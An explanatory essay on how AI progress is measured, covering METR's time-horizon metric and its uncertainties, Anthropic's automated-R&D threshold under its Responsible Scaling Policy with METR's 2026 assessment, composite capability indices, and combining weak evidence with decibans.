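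The success rate that matters depends on what the AI is used for. The blog post *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) argues that a 50% success rate on six-hour tasks is essentially useless, because a project might require three such tasks in a row. The chance of getting all three right would be 12.5%, compared with 51% at a success rate of 80%.

But someone who can easily check the result can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. METR's data suggest that retrying helps less than this. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed third is 50%, three attempts would raise the overall rate from 50% to only 62.5%. That could still be enough for a hacker who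 needs to succeed only once.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. A researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper explains that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### How precise the estimates are

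METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, or three and a half doublings, which is about two years of progress at the pace METR first reported, one doubling every seven months. The METR author wrote "I really have no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are a little more precise because their results are correlated, but the author still saw little point in caring whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

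One reason for the wide intervals is a shortage of long tasks. Critics complained that only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the total from 170 tasks to 228, and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, to 31. The larger set soon had too few long tasks as well. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, when only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. When METR added the model to the graph in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

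With so few long tasks, the estimates for the best models depend heavily on how METR fits the curve. In March 2026 METR corrected its fitting procedure, in which a penalty on large values of $\beta$ had made the curves too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and for the best models there were hardly any tasks that long to constrain the fit. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

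A model could become more reliable and get a worse headline figure, as a test by the same METR researcher shows. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When the researcher changed its results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The failures on short tasks had kept the curve shallow, and without them it dropped more steeply on long tasks.

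A handful of tasks can affect the estimate as much as the shape of the curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five AI research tasks called RE-Bench. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on them. METR's researcher found the high scores legitimate and suspected the drop mainly showed how noisy the measure is.

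The human times are noisy too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than their measured times, because tasks whose times are overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this could reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, though the researcher was very unsure of the size of the reduction.

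Most of the alternatives in the analysis lowered the 50% horizon, but generally not below the published confidence interval. The analysis would have given someone who remembered "12 hours" for Opus 4.6 a reason to revise that figure, but not someone who remembered "between 5 and 66 hours".

### Common misreadings

The term "time horizon" doesn't mean the length of time an AI system can work alone, although it sounds as if it does. The table compares this and other misreadings with explanations from METR's page and from the original paper's author.

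| Misreading of an 8-hour horizon | METR's explanation |
|---|---|
| The model can work alone for 8 hours. | The 8 hours are a human expert's time. Models are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. |
| It can do any intellectual task that takes a person 8 hours. | The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter. |
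| People can safely hand it any task under 8 hours. | Some tasks require a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. |
| It can replace an employee for a day. | The comparison is with a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. |
| Doing 1,000 one-hour maths problems would show a 1,000-hour horizon. | That is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. |
| The model with the longest horizon on the graph is the most capable one available. | METR doesn't test every model. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both missing. |

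Coast FM made a different mistake when it reported that AI was getting "twice as good" every seven months. METR had found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a true interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal improvements, as degrees Celsius represent equal rises in temperature. METR's trend is an exponential curve if the vertical axis shows hours and a straight line if it shows the number of doublings. Neither version shows whether going from 1 hour to 2 is as big an improvement as going from 8 to 16.

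People have also used the graph to predict when AI will reach human level. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 update, takes growth of ten times a year as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be about three years away, although it expects growth to slow. Such a forecast needs assumptions about how long a horizon AGI requires, which METR's data don't show, and about whether growth will speed up. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, changing only the assumption about whether growth speeds up can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, according to the METR author.

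Still, some conclusions from a single point have held up. When METR published GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post called it strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose curve reached about four hours by the end of that year, and couldn't see how any model would get there in time. Even Opus 4.6, released the following February, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. METR's measurements can't distinguish 25 minutes from 30, but they were precise enough to cast doubt on a prediction that required a nearly tenfold increase in a few months.

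### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on abilities that could help AI speed up its own development. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

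A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about ten times a year, compared with 3.3 times for a doubling time of seven months. Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both say that the original graph showed a doubling every four months. That is closer to METR's tentative figure for 2024 onwards, which rested on six data points, than to its long-run figure of about seven months. Readers of either article would think the pace had hardly changed, when it is now almost twice the original long-run estimate.

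The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have improved on these tasks too. METR rated designs produced by models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", but those produced by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can presumably clear that bar without being useful to METR. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so they are unlikely to produce a line as memorable as the one for software.

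The difference is probably due to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works well when a computer can check an answer at once, as in much of programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply when nobody can define success precisely or when feedback takes months, as it may when a researcher chooses a new direction. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics and cautioned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

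A graph based on automatically marked tasks will therefore tend to show the abilities that are improving fastest. The METR author explains that this is hard to avoid because developers can train models on any task a computer can grade, so a benchmark of such tasks will probably overestimate performance on real work unless its tasks are more realistic than the developers' own.

### How robust the doubling time is

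METR's defenders can point out that the trend doesn't depend on getting any one model's horizon right. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this by reanalysing METR's data. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, but ErnestScribbler took into account that these times often come from only a few attempts, that some people failed, and that some times are estimates.

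The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, whereas most of the changes METR's researcher had tried lowered them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

It makes sense that the doubling time is more stable. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is twice as long too, but the time between doublings stays the same.

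An error that affects only the longest tasks changes the trend, but only slightly if the tasks span a wide enough range of lengths. METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of about 13.3 doublings. If the shortest tasks have the right length and the longest are only half as long as METR thinks, the true range is 12.3 doublings. A trend covering the whole range would then have a doubling time about 8% longer.

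The same error could seriously distort comparisons over a short period. The rise from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is only 1.3 doublings, so overestimating the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two could account for most of it. Tom Cunningham of METR raised a similar concern about the acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks had no measured human times. The evidence for the long-run doubling time is therefore stronger than the evidence that progress has recently sped up.

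ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, their quick times would make the hard tasks look too short, and AI progress would be *faster* than the graph shows.

### Cotra's forecasts

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Less than two months later, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. This gave Cotra reason to think that she had underestimated progress, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

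Cotra looked at the individual tasks instead of taking the 12-hour figure literally. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, four of them reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), projects that would take people weeks or months. Cotra therefore no longer thought it likely that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December. Her new forecast was more than 100 hours, though she warned that "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down" at that length, as AI Productivity reports.

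METR's November update gives a time horizon of a working week, or roughly 40 hours. That is well above the central guess in Cotra's January forecast and at the top of its range, but well below 100 hours. She was right that the forecast was too low, but she may then have corrected too far. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

The individual results are better evidence that Opus 4.6 could do some very long tasks than the 12-hour figure is. But Cotra herself describes the browser and the compiler as very well-specified projects, so they are weak evidence about work in which people first have to find out what needs doing.

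### Benchmarks and companies' own work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam finds that extrapolating METR's trend gives an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

The ratios of 33 and 41 compare estimates for the same models. Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by METR's measure. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. These larger ratios are less fair comparisons, because they may partly reflect another company's lead.

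None of these ratios uses METR's measurements of the models. Naam's comparison relies on an extrapolation from ECI, Epoch AI's *composite index* (a single score calculated from many separate measures). The conversion into hours could have added to the gap. As a rough check, if GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its curve is as shallow as Opus 4.6's, its 80% horizon would be about 4 hours, still 20 times as long as 12 minutes.

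The companies' own accounts support Naam on the direction of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) calls AI's research abilities a "jagged frontier". According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report, finds no significant speedup in the whole process of AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

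In September, however, OpenAI had announced that it now had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, because a model can succeed at some tasks that take people days and still fail more than a fifth of the tasks that take them half an hour.

A few hopeless tasks can also shorten the 80% horizon dramatically. Take a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6, and suppose that 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible whatever their length, perhaps because a file is missing. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the model has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. These figures are invented, but the curve is close to Opus 4.6's:

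| | No impossible tasks | 15% impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 80% horizon | 71 minutes | 7 minutes |

The 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of ten, while the 50% horizon falls by less than half. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon at all. One of the objections Naam answers is that some tasks are impossible. A model's failure on a task reveals a real weakness only if a person could have completed it, for example by asking a colleague for a missing file.

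The human times may not be comparable either. METR times people who are new to a project, which it says probably overestimates how long an expert would need in their usual job. If a company instead records how long its own staff would take, the same task might count as five hours on METR's scale and one hour on the company's.

METR has found some of the same weaknesses that Naam describes. In its studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of real research tasks that AI can reliably complete. Some readers might take his title to mean that METR mismeasured performance on its own tasks, but his evidence doesn't show that.

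A constant gap would also matter less than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons for real work were also doubling every 3.6 months, they would be only about 18 months behind the benchmark.

Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing. He says OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, the delay could be far longer than 18 months. Going from 12 minutes to 40 hours takes 7.6 doublings, which is about two years and three months at the benchmark's pace but more than seven and a half years at one doubling a year.

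Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a long-run growth rate, particularly at a success rate so sensitive to impossible tasks. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis can't settle the question because it uses only METR's tasks. Naam has little data from Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A year of internal results from all three companies, with impossible tasks marked and human times measured the same way, would be much better evidence about real research work than another point on METR's graph.

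## What happened when a danger threshold came to rest on one index?

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a danger threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In February 2026 the company judged, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that its models were well short of automating research. By November, the threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress, and the main evidence outsiders could check was a chart of one composite index, which suggested Anthropic's progress had become about 1.9 times as fast.

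### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic had tested whether its models could carry out research tasks, but the tests became too easy for them. The forum user wunan reports in *wunan's shortform* that one of the company's system cards (documents it publishes alongside new models) described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. The February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, therefore relied mainly on the staff survey. The report argued that the model couldn't easily replace even entry-level researchers, so the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

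METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found this evidence inadequate. The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same answers as sixteen who each saw a 1% chance.

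Five of the 16 didn't choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

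METR also thought the survey was biased towards reassuring answers. Staff read in its introduction that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR already doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, because of its own trials with software developers.

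The small sample would have been a problem even with better wording. If 17% of Anthropic's researchers had thought that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 5% of the time. The participants also worked at the same company with the same model, so they could have made the same mistake.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion.

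One of METR's objections was that Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, when AI could speed up progress enormously before that. If it did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, research could already be moving dangerously fast.

### A threshold based on speed

The policy in force since July 2026 covers this possibility. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. It could have a model that can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in a single year.

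"Normal" here means both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. So the company needs a measure of progress, a baseline and an explanation of the cause, and it can be wrong about any of them.

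In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was a speed-up of just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher than 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

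"Less than 2" accurately describes 1.97, but a reader would hardly guess from it how close the company was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, while agreeing that catastrophic risks from them were low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed it by then.

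### How a composite index is built

To say that progress as a whole has doubled, someone has to combine many benchmarks. A plain average doesn't work well, because developers rarely test every model on every benchmark, and a model that took only the hardest ones would look worse than it is. *Item response theory*, a method from exam design, gets around this by estimating every model's ability and every test's difficulty together. It uses the formula for exam questions with one extra number:

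$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of test $j$ that model $i$ should get right, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the test's difficulty. The extra number, $a_j$, is the test's *discrimination*, or how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

Take two models and three tests, with invented scores and a discrimination of 1 throughout:

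| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% | 50% | not taken |
| Model Y | not taken | 88% | 50% |

The averages are equal, but Y is clearly better, because it did better on the one test that both models took. If test 2 has a difficulty of 0, X's score of 50% gives it an ability of 0, and Y's score of 88% gives it an ability of 2. The other two scores then put test 1's difficulty at −2 and test 3's at 2. The formula also predicts that X would get about 12% on test 3 and Y about 98% on test 1, the tests they didn't take.

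In this example the whole comparison depends on test 2. If Y's training data had included leaked questions from that test, the estimates of Y's ability and of test 3's difficulty would both be too high. An index with dozens of overlapping benchmarks is less fragile, but it still depends on the tests that connect older models to newer ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI is the best-known index of this type. Its scale arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets water's freezing point at 0 and its boiling point at 100. Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI, which also covers models it hasn't released.

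### Reading acceleration from the slope

The speed-up in an index is its recent slope, in points per year, divided by its earlier slope. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent AECI trend at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year.

Changing the size of every point on the index doesn't affect the measured speed-up, because it multiplies both slopes by the same amount. Stretching or compressing only part of the scale does affect it, even though the models stay in the same order. Suppose an index goes from 100 to 115 in one year and from 115 to 144 in the next, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If the hardest tests are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, so that each point above 115 represents only half as much ability, then the second year's gain is worth 14.5 points and there was no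 acceleration.

Lewis raised this problem about the time horizon, and it has a large effect on AECI. Brinsa reports that when METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Saturation makes the top of the scale even less reliable. In the formula, going from 98% to 99% on a test requires the same increase in ability as going from 50% to 67%. On a 100-question test, going from 98% to 99% means getting one more question right, and that question could easily be faulty.

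### METR's November 2026 assessment

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it investigated the acceleration. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

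Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 times or 3 times. AECI gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

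A result like this can't settle whether the speed-up has reached 2. Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Even that is too precise, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out uncertainty about the choice of models and the shape of the scale.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, hadn't caused the acceleration. Its subjective guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, then without AI, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.18 times as fast as before. AI would therefore have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18). The policy's baseline includes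 the pace that Anthropic would expect without AI, so 1.6 is arguably as relevant to the threshold as 1.9.

Much of METR's reasoning is missing from the public report. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

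Readers were left with METR's judgment and the AECI chart. They have good reason to give the judgment some weight, since METR saw the private evidence and still arrived at about 2. But they can't tell how independent that evidence is of the chart.

### Did progress speed up, or jump once?

If Anthropic's pace rose from 15 points a year to 29 in October 2025, its models should have been about 7 points above the old trend about half a year later, in spring 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, roughly as expected. Claude Opus 4.7, another model from that spring, was only about 1 point above it, though a general speed-up in research should have helped both models.

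Mythos Preview may instead have been a one-off jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model, mentions leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than the Opus models. If extra computing power explained the jump, progress might slow again.

The table shows how far above the old trend a new top model would be under three explanations, if a jump happened six months after October 2025:

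| | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Steady pace of 1.9 times | 7 points | 14 points |
| Jump, then the old pace | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 5.8 points | 10.5 points |

The three explanations are almost indistinguishable at six months, so the later models matter most, and several of these were unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone fit a one-time jump at Mythos, but that adding the unreleased models rules this out. METR similarly found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

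The 1.63 times pace in the table's last row comes from dprkay, who had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. One version, with a jump at Mythos and then a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the data quite well. When dprkay delayed the change in slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the new slope was 1.69 times as steep. METR's evidence against *only* a jump doesn't count against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. METR's statement about training compute may not count against it either, since compute could have grown at a steady rate overall while Anthropic used an unusually large share of it for one model.

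The internal models also provide less information than the number of dots suggests. Two of them have the same dates as public models, and dprkay suspects that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the models in each pair share much of their error.

Even so, dprkay concluded that Anthropic was probably progressing about twice as fast by autumn 2026, but more like 1.5 times as fast for much of the year, which is fairly close to METR's conclusion. All of these figures are within METR's interval. The chart is decent evidence that progress sped up after October 2025, but it doesn't help much in determining whether the factor was 1.6 or 2.

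### The baseline and the cause

The speed-up also depends on the slope before October 2025. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before then, which could make the later increase look larger. If its normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, 29 points a year is a speed-up of only 1.45. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The results may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The policy compares progress with the *fastest* sustained pace before AI helped much, so a slow stretch is a poor baseline.

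The blogger nostalgebraist questions the cause of the speed-up in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On ECI, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's pace didn't increase then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Both speed-ups may have come from the large-scale reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

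If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's slope could double without meeting the threshold, since the policy requires automation to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. METR answers that other factors mattered in late 2025 but that AI explains most of the acceleration now. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this. One of Anthropic's researchers told METR they favoured a different explanation, but this was partly redacted too, and the public version identifies it only as a "non-AI factor". Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest non-AI factor.

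### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She also argued that doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

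Capabilities improve through better algorithms, at a rate $g_A$, and through more training compute, at a rate $g_C$. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{2(g_A+g_C)-g_C}{g_A} = 2+\frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

If compute previously contributed at least half as much as algorithms and at most the same amount, the factor is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra widened this to between 2 and 3, partly because AI may not explain the whole speed-up. She then assumed that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the work done. Doubling or tripling that progress therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so she settled on a guess of about 10 times as much.

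In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds this a surprisingly good match for her model's range of 4 to 9 times, but her model could have fit very different answers. The range would be 8 to 27 times if progress grew with the cube root of the work, and about 3 to 5 times if it grew with the work to the power of two-thirds. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence.

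There are good reasons to distrust such figures. Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. AI may speed up programming much more than the rest of a researcher's work, and experiments still have to wait for computing power.

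### Do two indices confirm each other?

The change in Anthropic's pace in late 2025 also appears in Epoch AI's index, which is useful evidence against some kinds of error. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own index. An outside index is less exposed to that problem.

But two indices that share benchmarks also share those benchmarks' errors. Suppose that each index averages 20 tests with independent errors of equal size, and that 15 of the tests are the same. The correlation between the two indices' errors is then 0.75. Averaging them reduces the typical error by only about 6%, compared with 29% if they had no tests in common. (The numbers of tests are invented.)

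Replacing the shared tests wouldn't make the indices fully independent, because most of the new tests would probably still be the automatically marked tasks on which models improve fastest. In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI progress. It found acceleration in ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. It found none in the fourth measure, which was based on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, one result from a differently designed test is better evidence of how general the acceleration is than another index built from similar benchmarks would be.

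Numerical agreement can also be a coincidence. METR's latest time horizons are doubling about 1.9 times as fast as in its original long-run trend, which seems to confirm AECI. But the speed-up is only a factor of 1.1 when compared with METR's tentative figure for 2024 onwards, which is closer to AECI's baseline period. The time horizon also tracks the best models from all developers, for which METR's index analysis gave a speed-up of 1.4.

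### Anthropic's declaration

Anthropic then declared that it had met the threshold, but did not base this on the index reaching 2. As Zinner recounts, the company filed three versions of the documents for its stock market listing in about two weeks. In the 26 October version, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

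The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card was about one model and the filing was about where the company expected its research to go.

Using expectations makes sense for a threshold meant to give warning. AECI is a lagging indicator of research speed, because the work that produces a better model comes before the model's score. On METR's figures, the gap between the old and new trends grows by only about 1.2 points a month. If a model's score is uncertain by 3 points, the gap takes two and a half months to become that large, and it takes longer to be confident that the gap is real.

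However, forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than a chart. Zinner points out that the filing names no specific future models and doesn't give the size or timing of the expected acceleration. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't describe them.

Anthropic's policy for when the threshold is met also includes plans to record critical AI development activity, use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and AI systems, and systematically test whether its models are aligned with the company's intentions. In the 10 November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

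## How should several weak signals be combined?

When METR assessed Anthropic's pace of progress, it had a benchmark index, staff polls, interviews and data on computing power, none of which could settle the question alone. Probability theory has an exact rule for combining such evidence, but it requires knowing how reliable each signal is and how much error the signals share. People who monitor AI mostly have to guess both, so they also need simpler rules that work reasonably well when the guesses are inaccurate.

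### Adding up the evidence

Each independent result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Alan Turing used this method as a codebreaker in the Second World War. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) describes the unit he introduced, the *deciban*, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, thought a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive intuitively.

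Take the invented test from earlier, which raises an alarm for 70% of models that have a dangerous capability and for 10% of those that lack it. An alarm is worth +8.5 decibans and a quiet result −4.8. If an evaluator starts at 5% and runs three independent tests of this quality, the results add up like this:

| Alarms | Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 343 | +25.4 | 95% |
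| 2 of 3 | 16 | +12.1 | 46% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.78 | −1.1 | 3.9% |
| 0 of 3 | 0.04 | −14.3 | 0.2% |

Someone who hears only about the one alarm should raise their estimate from 5% to 27%, but if they also know that the other two tests were quiet, their estimate should end up slightly below 5%. If the news covers the alarm and the quiet results appear only in an appendix, most readers will become more worried when they should become slightly less worried.

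Tests are "independent" here if one test's result doesn't help predict another's among models that have the capability, and the same is true among models that lack it. Independent tests can still agree often, because a model with the capability tends to test positive on all of them.

Engineers use the same sum to combine reports from networks of sensors. If detector $i$ has a detection rate of $d_i$ and a false alarm rate of $f_i$, the total evidence is

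$$\sum_{\text{alarms}} \log\frac{d_i}{f_i} + \sum_{\text{quiet}} \log\frac{1-d_i}{1-f_i}$$

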